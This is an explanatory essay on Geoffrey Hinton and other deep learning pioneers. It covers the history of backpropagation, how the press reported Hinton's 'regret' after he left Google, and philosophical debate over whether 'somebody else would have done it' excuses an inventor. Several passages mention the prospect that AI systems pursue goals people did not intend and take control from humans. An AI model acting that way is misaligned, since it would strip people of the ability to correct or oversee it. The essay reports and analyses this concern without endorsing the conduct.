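# Deep learning pioneers' regret and the comparison with Oppenheimer

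## Who the pioneers are and what they warn about

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind machine translation, most image recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT. It grew out of research on artificial neural networks that a fairly small group of scientists pursued from the 1980s on, for much of that time against their colleagues' advice. Several of these pioneers now warn that AI could escape human control. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who left Google in 2023, saying that part of him regretted his life's work. Journalists have often portrayed him as an inventor who came to fear what he made, and many have compared him to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

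### Neural networks and backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A photograph goes in as a list of numbers for its pixels. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights, adds them up and passes on a result, until the last units give, say, a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Nobody writes rules for telling cats from dogs. Anna Davour, in the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), compares ordinary software to a recipe that a computer follows step by step, and contrasts it with a neural network, which works from examples.

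Training is the search for good weights. The network usually starts with random ones, so its first answers are worthless. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" score of 0.2 when the right score is 1. The error is the gap between the two. Backpropagation works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and goes on to the next example. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A single backward pass gives the corrections for all the weights, which takes far less computation than running the network again to test each one.

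Backpropagation removed an old objection to neural networks. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights could not do some simple things, such as tell whether two inputs were the same. Networks with more layers could, but nobody had a good way to train the middle layers. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, where he began his doctorate in 1972, Hinton recalled that nearly everyone there took the 1969 result as proof that the whole approach was nonsense. Backpropagation, which came into wide use in the mid-1980s, made the middle layers trainable. It was not guaranteed to find the best weights, only fairly good ones, and many researchers went on assuming that this would make it fail, though by Hinton's account they hardly ever checked.

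The method needed far more data and computing power than early researchers had. When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh, about 40 researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. The network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 had 30 units and 435 connections, fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, and his computer could not handle a version with 100 units. Davour compares this with current language models, which can have more than a trillion such numbers. The internet later supplied text and pictures in quantities no laboratory could have collected, and chips designed for video games turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, which Hinton realised early, according to the podcast *Machine Learning*. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used two such chips to train AlexNet, a network that beat the best existing methods of image recognition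 by a wide margin. Hinton told his Edinburgh interviewers that this was when "the dam broke". Researchers have kept improving the design of networks, but they still train them with backpropagation.

The long delay affects what the pioneers could have foreseen. Hinton spent decades on a technique that could do very little. In a 2023 profile for *The New Yorker*, which Chip Scanlan annotated for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, Joshua Rothman wrote that Hinton thought the work might come to fruition a century later, after his own death.

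### The pioneers

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them the award for the "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks central to computing, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Hinton's best-known contribution is a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that showed what networks could learn through backpropagation. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, received his share for work on modelling sequences, representing words as long lists of numbers and developing networks that generate realistic images, as Wan (2019) reported in *Hinton, LeCun & Bengio Named 2018 ACM Turing Award Laureates*. LeCun, who was for many years the chief AI scientist at Facebook and its parent company Meta, developed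 convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. He did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, GeekWire noted. The three disagree about the danger, which LeCun thinks is greatly exaggerated.

In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield. Hopfield had developed a network that stores patterns and can restore a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy. In 1985 Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski extended it into the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of a set of examples and can produce new examples like them.

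Deep learning had no single inventor, though the press usually needs one. The Nobel committee singled out the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton described to his Edinburgh interviewers as a great idea that "never worked that well". Today's chatbots depend far more on backpropagation, and Hinton has credited Rumelhart with the basic idea. Before Rumelhart, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks in 1974. On the day of the Nobel announcement, Hinton called the prize a recognition of "a large community of people", according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), and thanked Rumelhart, Sejnowski, Bengio, LeCun and his own students. He was partly being polite, but the description is also accurate, and it complicates any story in which one man invented the technology and must answer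 for it.

It is unclear who first called Hinton the "godfather of AI", but the phrase is older than his warnings. Around 2017 he told London's *Daily Telegraph* that he felt "slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather", according to a University of Toronto summary of the profile. When the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him in June 2025 why people call him that, Hinton replied that not many people had believed neural networks could be made to work, according to a transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). On that account, the title recognises his persistence more than any invention. The ACM had similarly praised all three Turing laureates for staying with the subject when their peers doubted it, as Silicon Republic's *'Nobel prize of computing' reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* reported. By 2023 the name was also being used to show readers why they should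 listen to Hinton, as when CBS News opened its headline about his departure from Google with "Godfather of artificial intelligence".

### What the warning is about

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The main fear is that systems more capable than people will pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct.

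Hinton also warns of other dangers, which he keeps separate from this one. In December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he divided the risks by who is in control. In the short term, people are still in control, and the risk is that they misuse AI or share its benefits badly. He included job losses that widen the gap between rich and poor, fake videos that corrupt elections, cyberattacks and the design of dangerous viruses. He said phishing attacks had risen by 1,200 per cent in a year, probably in large part because of language models. Discrimination by AI systems troubled him less than it does others, because researchers can freeze a system's weights and measure its bias, which they cannot do with a human judge. In the longer term, the risk is that the systems themselves take over.

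Misuse and existential catastrophe can overlap, since someone might use AI to help design a virus that kills nearly everyone. The distinction is still useful because the dangers call for different remedies and rest on different kinds of evidence. Fraud and fake videos already exist, and investigators can count them. To judge whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, everyone has to reason from theory, experiments and smaller failures. Newspaper readers can do little to check such reasoning, so they are likely to rely on the standing of whoever presents it.

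Hinton said in the Edinburgh interview that he stressed the existential threat because people recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. He was less certain about it than headlines tend to suggest. In the Nobel interview he put the chance of AI smarter than humans at 50 per cent within roughly four to nineteen years. That estimate covers when such AI will arrive, not how likely it is to take over. He thought it crazy to be sure that it would or that it wouldn't.

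### Regret and the old story of the inventor

Reports about the pioneers often blur regret, remorse and guilt. Regret is the wish that something had gone differently. Someone who sells a house a year before prices double may regret the sale without having done anything wrong. Remorse is the pain of having done wrong, usually with a wish to make amends, and the seller might feel it after hiding a leaking roof from the buyer. Guilt can mean either having done wrong or feeling that one has, so the seller who hid the leak is guilty even if untroubled by it. A writer who changes "regrets" to "guilt" in a headline therefore adds an accusation, even if unintentionally.

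Accusations of that kind come easily because the story is so old. In news and film, the remorseful inventor comes to fear or regret what he made and warns the public. The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes (2003), in *From alchemy to artificial intelligence*, sorted the scientists of Western literature into seven recurring types, among them the evil alchemist, the foolish scientist, the noble hero and "the helpless scientist", who cannot control the outcome of the work. Good scientists are in the minority. Haynes traced the pattern to people's fear of specialised knowledge that they lack and whose effects they cannot control.

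Haynes argued in *The Alchemist in Fiction* (2006) that two characters supplied most of the material. Writers have used the first, Faust, the scholar who makes a pact with the devil, to teach opposite morals. In the German version of 1587 he earns his damnation, in Christopher Marlowe's play he is a gifted man wasted, and for the German Romantics he became a noble rebel like Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. The second, Victor Frankenstein in Mary Shelley's novel of 1818, is closer to the modern type, the maker who has a change of heart and warns others. He works in secret to create a living being, feels "breathless horror and disgust" as soon as he succeeds, and cannot restrain what he has made. Later he tells his story to Walton, an explorer with an obsession of his own, and explains its moral to him.

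Shelley added some of Frankenstein's remorse later, however. Haynes follows the critic Marilyn Butler, who argued that Shelley gave him his "suitably remorseful statements" when she revised the book in 1831, because she feared she would otherwise be forced to withdraw it, as had happened with a controversial work on physiology. Most readers have known the revised version. If Butler is right, Shelley added this famous repentance partly to make a risky book acceptable.

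Haynes (2015), in *Science and Literature. Are the Knowledge Wars Finally Over?*, described a gentler figure who appeared in the twentieth century, the well-meaning scientist whose discovery passes into the hands of corporations, governments or the military. Such characters lose control in a technological or a managerial sense, and Hinton's two groups of risks divide in much the same way. Misuse is a managerial loss of control, since other people decide what the invention is for, while an AI takeover would be a technological one, like Frankenstein's.

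After the Nobel announcement, Fortune (2024) called Hinton "a walking paradox" and an archetype of a certain kind of brilliant scientist, and compared him to Prometheus. Hinton does share the alarm of Victor Frankenstein, Mary Shelley's "Modern Prometheus". The likeness is otherwise poor, because Hinton published his methods, taught them to students and worked among colleagues, while Frankenstein worked alone and in secret.

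Haynes's evidence is also limited because it comes from novels and films. It shows that the plot is familiar, but not how people respond when a real scientist fits it. The old villain is also less dominant than he was. In *Re-forming the Scientist*, Haynes reported a near reversal since the start of this century, with many more scientists appearing as ordinary people. Someone reading about Hinton in a newspaper may well see a decent man with expert knowledge and trust the warning more for that reason. The same reader may also recognise the plot, take an interest in Hinton's conscience, and never think about the machines. The open questions are whether the remorseful-inventor story gives anyone good reason to believe the warning, and whether it distracts people from asking if the warning is true.

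## What Hinton has said about regret, and how it was reported

The sentence "Hinton regrets his life's work" could mean he thinks that he did wrong, that the work may turn out badly, or that the world might be better off without AI. Interviewers have asked him about regret so often since 2023 that he has addressed all three, usually adding that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Someone who read only the headlines would struggle to distinguish these claims. Much of the confusion dates from one week in May 2023, when Hinton announced that he was leaving Google.

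### Leaving Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, at 65, when the company paid $44 million for a small firm he had set up with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. He told Bartlett, in the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that he wanted the money for a son with learning difficulties and knew he would never earn enough as an academic. He stayed at Google for ten years. Towards the end he was looking for ways to run language models on hardware that used far less energy, more as a brain does, and during this work he changed his mind about the danger of AI.

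Hinton realised that digital networks can share knowledge in a way that brains cannot. Two copies of the same network, starting with identical weights, can read different parts of the internet and then average the changes in their weights, so that each copy has what both have learned. People have to put their knowledge into sentences, which Hinton reckons carry perhaps 100 bits of information each, while the copies exchange trillions. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) reports that the brain-like systems he was building had the human limitation and passed on what they knew slowly, as a teacher does. For almost fifty years he had assumed that the brain was the better design. He had also long thought that a machine able to explain why a joke was funny would really understand it, and Google's PaLM system could now do so. He had expected machines more intelligent than people to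 be 30 to 50 years away, or more, but by May 2023 he guessed five to 20 years.

The technology reporter Cade Metz broke the news of the resignation in The New York Times on 1 May. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Metz (2023) wrote that Hinton had quit "so he can freely speak out about the risks of AI". The same day, Hinton complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction recorded two later tweets in which he said that he had perhaps "over-reacted" and was "just correcting a nuance".

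Hinton thought Google had been careful with its chatbots. He saw the danger as coming from the technology itself and from competition between companies and between countries. People weighing his warning therefore had no reason to take his departure as a sign that he had seen Google do something dangerous, as they reasonably might have if he had resigned in protest.

Age was also a large part of why Hinton left Google. That week, at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, he gave several reasons, starting with being 75. His memory was getting worse, and he forgot things when he programmed. He mentioned his new view of digital intelligence after that. In 2025 he went further and told Bartlett that he left mainly because he wanted to retire. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked. But he thought that people who work for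 a big company censor themselves, and saying things that might damage it "just feels wrong to me". He said that only the exact date of his departure had to do with speaking freely at the conference. In a December 2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had timed it for his conversation with the Times. Both accounts may be true, since the two events were days apart.

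Journalists have mostly left Hinton's retirement plans out of their accounts of why he left Google. Toronto Life wrote that Hinton, having decided that AI might push humanity to the brink, "couldn't just carry on with his work". In a press release a few days after the conference, MIT Technology Review (2023) described him as leaving Google "following his change in views" about the technology he had helped to build. These accounts are not exactly false, and Hinton encouraged them, since in his tweet on 1 May he gave talking about the dangers as his reason and did not mention his age. But they suggest that he walked out on his life's work in horror, when he had reached the age at which he had always meant to stop and chose a useful week to do it.

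### From "slight regrets" to "regrets his life's work"

Metz's article contained the sentence that people have associated with Hinton ever since: "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." This is Metz's paraphrase, but he then quotes Hinton directly, saying that he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The quotation gives the paraphrase some support, because people do not usually console themselves about things that don't trouble them. By calling this an excuse, Hinton also seemed to admit that it might not be a good one. The Times headline was about his departure and the danger ahead, and did not mention regret.

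Fortune published its own version online that afternoon, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). According to the headline, Hinton regretted his life's work because it was hard to keep AI from "bad actors"; the qualifier "a part of him" was left out. Metz had also quoted Hinton on bad actors, but further down, after two paragraphs about the industry, and had not presented this as the reason for the regret. Prakash put that quotation first and followed it immediately with the "normal excuse", as if Hinton had said the two things together.

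The "because" that Fortune added distorts Hinton's position more than the missing "part", since it ties his regret to a danger that did not surprise him. Hinton told Bartlett that some risks, such as autonomous weapons, "were always very obvious", and Metz reported that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. If he regretted his work because of a danger he had always known about, he would come close to admitting that he had done wrong. He says he failed to foresee a different danger, that machines might outstrip people so soon.

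Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* kept the qualification "a part of him" in the line under its headline. The Verge, a technology news site, said in its headline that Hinton was leaving "with regrets and fears about his life's work" and included the qualification only in the text. Mind Matters, a site that covers natural and artificial intelligence, used the headline "Godfather of AI: I Regret What I've Done", although Metz had only paraphrased Hinton's mixed feelings and had quoted no such sentence.

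Hinton corrected the record at EmTech Digital on 3 May, saying that Metz, the Times reporter, had pressed him about regret and that he had conceded only "slight regrets". MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the appearance as a warning, in which he told the audience, "I'm sounding the alarm." Readers cannot check the two accounts of the interview against each other, because Metz did not quote the words Hinton had used in his dining room in Toronto. The accounts are fairly close, since part of Hinton could have had slight regrets. They differ mainly over where the idea came from. Times readers would have assumed that Hinton volunteered it, but by his account he gave way to a persistent question. His tweets of 1 May give Metz some support, since they were all about Google and the newspaper's standing and did not dispute the sentence about regret.

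Few people seem to have noticed the correction, although the magazine released the whole interview as a podcast within a week. On 4 May Fortune (2023) again wrote that Hinton regretted his life's work. On 30 May the Times's podcast, The Daily, released an episode with Metz as the guest, titled *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023). "Some regrets" is close to what Hinton said he had conceded, but the newspaper had now put in a title what it had originally left to the third paragraph.

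Around the same time, Hinton called a headline from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, dishonest. It combined his warning that AI could wipe out humans with the remark that there was "money to be made" in the meantime. He complained that a journalist had said the part about money, but nobody reading the headline would know that. The reports of his regret had much the same fault, because editors had placed other people's words so close to his name that they looked like his.

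That month, a CNN interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood up more for earlier critics such as Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who, in the interviewer's account, had been forced out of Google for voicing her concerns. Hinton answered, without expressing regret, that her concerns were "rather different" from his and less serious than the possibility of machines taking over.

### No regrets, late 2023

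For the rest of that year Hinton sounded fairly positive about the technology, though not about its safety. On 5 May he tweeted that AI had so many possible benefits that people should keep developing it, while putting comparable resources into safety. Fortune (2023) reported this alongside his comment to Reuters that a pause in development was "utterly unrealistic". *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’: Hinton* (Hemmadi, 2023), published by the Canadian business site The Logic, reported that he told a technology conference in Toronto at the end of June that progress in AI "is inevitable, and is probably good".

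He was less settled than those remarks suggest. At EmTech Digital he had said that for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, as he now did, it "might be quite sensible" to stop developing these systems, though he thought it naive to expect that anyone would. Two days later he wrote the tweet in favour of carrying on. This may be partly because he did not believe stopping was possible. If companies and governments are going to continue whatever anyone says, it makes sense to argue about safety and leave aside whether the work is a good idea.

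Hinton told the American television programme 60 Minutes that October that he had no regrets. U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) summarised his reason as the technology's enormous potential. This defence holds if AI cures diseases and stays under control, but fails if AI destroys its makers. Since then he has mostly argued that the work was reasonable given what he knew when he did it, a defence that could hold even after a catastrophe.

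Joshua Rothman, who had interviewed Hinton at length for the New Yorker profile, said on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that Hinton was scared of the technology but "doesn't regret what he did". These are Rothman's words rather than Hinton's, but few journalists had spent as much time with him. The Toronto Life writer, who visited Hinton in September and then followed him to a conference in Las Vegas, found him enjoying himself. When someone at dinner asked him about the most exciting opportunity in AI, he joked that it was the chance "that it will kill us all". When old colleagues worried that he was damaging his reputation, he replied that he did not care about his legacy. He did not strike either reporter as penitent, though the jokes prove little, since people can joke about things they feel badly about.

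### Two kinds of regret

On 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton was asked whether he regretted his part in creating modern AI. He distinguished between two kinds of regret, as he has done ever since. One is feeling guilty about "doing something you shouldn't have done", as Firstpost quoted him. The other is regret about something you would do again in similar circumstances, though it may not end well. He said his was the second kind.

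He has since called the first kind guilty regret. The other kind can be called outcome regret, which means regretting how a choice turned out while believing it was reasonable when made. People who sell a house a year before prices double feel this kind of regret. Hinton's case is odd because the outcome he regrets has not happened. He was worried, in the ordinary sense, that systems more intelligent than people would take control. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* may have described his state of mind better than articles about his regret did.

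Reporters disagreed even about how Hinton worded his worry. Popular Science quoted him as saying that the overall consequence "might be" systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control. Firstpost's transcription has "will be", which turns a fear into a prediction. He much more likely meant "might be", since two months later he told the Nobel Prize's interviewer that it was crazy to be sure either way.

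Another headline that day was The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize*. Under it, the editors put Hinton's "normal excuse" quotation from May 2023, 17 months earlier. The quotation was still a convenient way to tell readers who he was, although by then he had corrected the original report on stage, denied any regret on national television and, within hours of the prize announcement, explained what kind of regret he had.

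Hinton made the distinction again in Stockholm that December, at a press conference before the Nobel ceremony. He said he had no guilty regret and in the same circumstances "would do the same again". But he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive sooner than he had thought, and he said, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier". The headline on the Canadian news site CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), is accurate apart from the typo.

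Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier is the nearest he has come to criticising his own conduct, and it does not fit neatly under either kind of regret. In October he defined guilty regret as regret for doing something one should not have done. In Stockholm in December he narrowed it to doing something one knew at the time to be wrong. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant the same thing both times, but some cases fit only the first definition. If a landlord never has the boiler checked and a tenant dies from a gas leak he did not know about, he has no guilty regret in the Stockholm sense, yet most people would say he ought to have found out. Someone who wishes he had thought about safety earlier is at least raising the question of whether he should have.

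Hinton told Bartlett in June 2025 that he had been "quite slow" to understand some of the risks, and that other people had recognised 20 years earlier that machines might one day become more intelligent than us. When Bartlett asked how he could have missed it, Hinton replied that the networks of 20 or 30 years ago were so much worse than people at seeing and at using language that the worry seemed silly.

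This defence is convincing for the 1980s. It is weaker for the years after 2012, when his own students had shown how well the method worked and he was employed by one of the companies best placed to scale it up. He did say in 2025 that ten years earlier he had not believed AI would get this far. But when he defends himself he tends to talk about what he did 40 years ago, and it is unclear whether his promise to do the same again "in the same circumstances" refers to those of 1985 or 2015.

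### Sadness without guilt

Bartlett also asked Hinton how he felt about his life's work. Hinton said the danger "sort of takes the edge off it". He did not feel "particularly guilty" about developing AI 40 years ago, because nobody then had any idea it would move so fast. But he said it was "a bit sad" that AI would not simply be a good thing, and he felt he now had a duty to talk about the risks. Bartlett pressed him to imagine looking decades ahead and finding that AI had led to human extinction. Hinton said he would use that knowledge to make people demand action from their governments, but he did not say how he would feel.

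The episode was titled "Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" Hinton closed by telling listeners that there was "still a chance" of developing AI that would not want to take over, and that he was agnostic about whether people would manage it. His plainest regret in the conversation was about his family. When Bartlett asked what he would have done differently in his career, Hinton said he wished he had spent more time with his wife, who had died of cancer, and with his children when they were little.

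In December 2025 Jany Hejuan Zhao, a publisher and the chief executive of a media company, asked Hinton whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. His reply, reported in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), is the fullest he has given. He said he did not feel guilty because he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks. He would do the same thing again with the same knowledge. He did regret, "a bit", that AI was coming faster than expected and that people might not have enough time to work out how to live with it.

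He then gave Zhao a second reason for not feeling guilty. He said the media love stories in which one person did something, but in science such stories are nearly always nonsense. Physics might have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, he said, but without him AI might have arrived only "a week or two" later. This was his old "normal excuse" with an estimate of the delay added, though he no longer called it an excuse. His denial also weakened slightly, from not feeling guilty to not feeling "that guilty". One word in a live conversation is weak evidence, but he had used a similar qualification with Bartlett, and someone entirely at ease with the first reason, ignorance, would hardly need to add a second.

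His tone was darker in January 2026, when he told the BBC's Newsnight that it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", according to Tom's Guide's *Why the 'Godfather of AI's' warnings about AI are getting serious attention*. Taken alone, these words are the strongest expression of personal regret that anyone has quoted from him, far stronger than the "slight regrets" of 2023. But in the same sentence he said he was also sad that the technology was now extremely dangerous and that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. He seems to have been sad about the combination, and a person can be sad about what became of his work and still think he was right to do it. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the interview, made his words sound more final by comparing him to "a man delivering a verdict on his own life's work", although his verdict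 was on what AI had become and how little people were doing about it.

### Whether the world would be better off without it

The furthest Hinton has gone toward regret is to say "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it", which TechRadar used as the title of an article published on 4 November 2026. He had been warning that governments might not regulate AI properly until there was a major catastrophe, and that the technology could tear society apart by widening the gap between rich and poor. According to TechRadar's summary, he thought there was still time.

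Hinton had not said this before, and it is a different kind of claim from those reporters had been attributing to him since 2023.

| Claim | Hinton's position | Main statements |
|---|---|---|
| I did wrong | Denies it, though he wishes he had thought about safety earlier | CKPG Today, December 2024; TMTPost, December 2025 |
| I would do the same again | Affirms it, given what he knew at the time | Firstpost, October 2024; CKPG Today, December 2024; TMTPost, December 2025 |
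| It may turn out badly | Affirms it, as a possibility | Nearly every interview since May 2023 |
| The world might be better without it | Called progress "probably good" in 2023; allowed in 2026 that people might have been better off without AI | Hemmadi, June 2023; TechRadar, November 2026 |

Hinton's view of his own conduct has hardly changed. He has rejected the charge of wrongdoing whenever anyone has raised it, and the distinction between two kinds of regret let him say more clearly what he had already tried to say at EmTech Digital. The headlines in CKPG Today and TMTPost match his words much better than most of those from 2023, perhaps because he had given reporters a distinction short enough to print.

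He has become gloomier about AI itself, but by less than the two remarks in the bottom row of the table suggest. He often puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure he described to Bartlett as "just gut". Someone who believes that can consistently say both that AI will probably be good and that people might have been better off without it. He could even think that developing it was a bad bet overall, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction could outweigh the likely benefits. He had already said in May 2023 that it might be sensible to stop developing it. By November 2026 he was also willing to question whether it should have been developed in the first place.

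Even this does not amount to regretting his life's work. He said that "we" might have been better off, meaning everyone, and he has said that his own absence would have delayed AI by a week or two. If he is right about that, he can wish that nobody had developed AI and still see no point in wishing that he alone had done something else.

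## Whether "somebody else would have done it" excuses an inventor

Hinton gives two reasons for not feeling guilty: he did not foresee the danger, and AI would have arrived at almost the same time without him. The claim that somebody else would have done the work is the bolder defence, because it would excuse him even if he had foreseen everything. It is known as the replaceability argument, and Hinton's version goes roughly like this:

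1. If Hinton had not worked on neural networks, other people would have done the same work.
2. AI would then have developed in much the same way and at much the same time.
3. People are to blame for a bad outcome only so far as they made it worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. Hinton is therefore hardly to blame for any harm that AI does.

Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, used the same argument in July 2002 to defend arms exports, saying that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* records. Anyone who relies on this argument must also give up credit, since a replaceable inventor deserves little praise for any cures that AI may help to find. Hinton seems to accept this, as he readily shares credit for his work.

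### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover published the classic discussion of this excuse, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", in 1975. The authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover worries that this excuses far too much, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and each of them could say the same.

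Glover still does not reject the argument outright. He judges acts by their consequences, and on that view an act that changes nothing cannot be wrong because of its results. But he thinks such acts are rarer than people suppose. The scientist might have spent those years on something useful, which the next applicant probably would not have done. Accepting the job also makes the research a little more respectable among colleagues who admire him, and refusing it might make the research a little less so. Glover remarks that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, because it would attract attention that most people's refusals would not.

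Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others join them. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, gives the example of a political party that loses votes because it already looks likely to lose.

Hinton's defence that somebody else would have done it is harder to sustain because neural networks were in a downward spiral. When he began his doctorate, his supervisor had just given up on them and wanted him to change subject, and afterwards he could not find a job in Britain. A field in that condition can shrink to nothing for a generation. Someone who stays, trains students and wins over sceptics may matter more than the inventor of any one method, and Hinton himself thinks this kind of persistence earned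 him the name "godfather".

The replaceability argument is strongest when many people want the same job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a doctor named Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If the next applicant would save nine, Sophie saves only one more by taking the job. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm and concludes that an altruistic person may sometimes do good by working in a harmful industry. One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. This reasoning depends on there being a next applicant, and in the 1970s people were not competing to work on neural networks.

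### Shared harm and complicity

Hinton also told Jany Hejuan Zhao in 2025 that "a large number of people working together" developed AI, as TMTPost reported. This is a separate defence from "somebody else would have done it", although he combines the two. The size of a person's contribution doesn't determine whether somebody else would have made it.

Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Their consciences trouble them, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If he is right, the responsibility for AI is divided among the many people who built it but doesn't disappear, and Hinton's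 share is larger than most.

Other philosophers distrust the idea of shares. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, calls it "creative bookkeeping", because my share of what a group did doesn't show what my own act changed. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, also rejects shares, but he holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the harm would have happened without it. This comes closer to the ordinary idea of complicity. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends Parfit's claim but denies that taking part matters morally in itself. Even philosophers who agree that the bandits did wrong therefore disagree about why.

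The dispute hardly matters for Hinton's early work, because the bandits know what is happening to the lunches, while researchers who improved neural networks in 1986 were not knowingly joining in anything harmful. Nobody was committing a wrong at the time, so they could hardly have been accomplices to one.

Complicity is a more serious charge when people know what they are contributing to. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, which says that lies may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not with my help. Glover thinks that people who live by it can end up caring more about their own moral purity than about what happens to everyone else. He was partly replying to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that a person's deepest commitments deserved more weight. In a well-known example from Williams, a chemist called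 George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory and knows that a keener rival will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse.

Hinton acted much like George when he moved to Canada to avoid Pentagon money, although the Pentagon could have funded another scientist instead. He evidently did not think then that being replaceable would excuse taking the money.

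### When everyone has the same excuse

Suppose five laboratories could each build a dangerous system, and all would prefer that nobody did. Each says truthfully that the other four will go ahead regardless, so all five build it. Each can then offer Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done it, even though together they could have prevented the system from being built.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a race to create digital emulations of human brains, in which a company might mistreat the emulations for fear of falling behind its rivals. The paper calls such reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", since each company that acts on the fear gives the others more reason for it. It also argues that the leading company has a special burden to avoid intensifying the race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race makes technical precautions and cooperation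 less likely, whether the race is real or only a story competitors tell about themselves.

Glover doubts that asking "What if everyone did that?" is a good answer to the five laboratories. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a full description of what each laboratory does must include that the others will go ahead anyway. If everyone in exactly that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if one of them stopped alone. He seems to be right about the single laboratory. But where the excuse works, it is also a reason to want a treaty or law that binds all five, and a laboratory that offers the excuse while opposing such a law is much harder to defend.

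Hinton has called for regulation, so he does not have that problem. There was also no race when he did the work that made him famous. The objection applies mainly to his decade at Google, where his presence surely made the field more attractive to other talented people.

### Whether AI would have come anyway, and when

Hinton's defence has some factual support, because several people discovered backpropagation independently. Linnainmaa and Werbos both discovered it before Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked out their version in early 1982. David Parker also found it, probably a little after they did but before they published. Hinton has said that using the chain rule of calculus in this way was not a new idea. Since these researchers reached the same result separately, no one of them can have been necessary to it.

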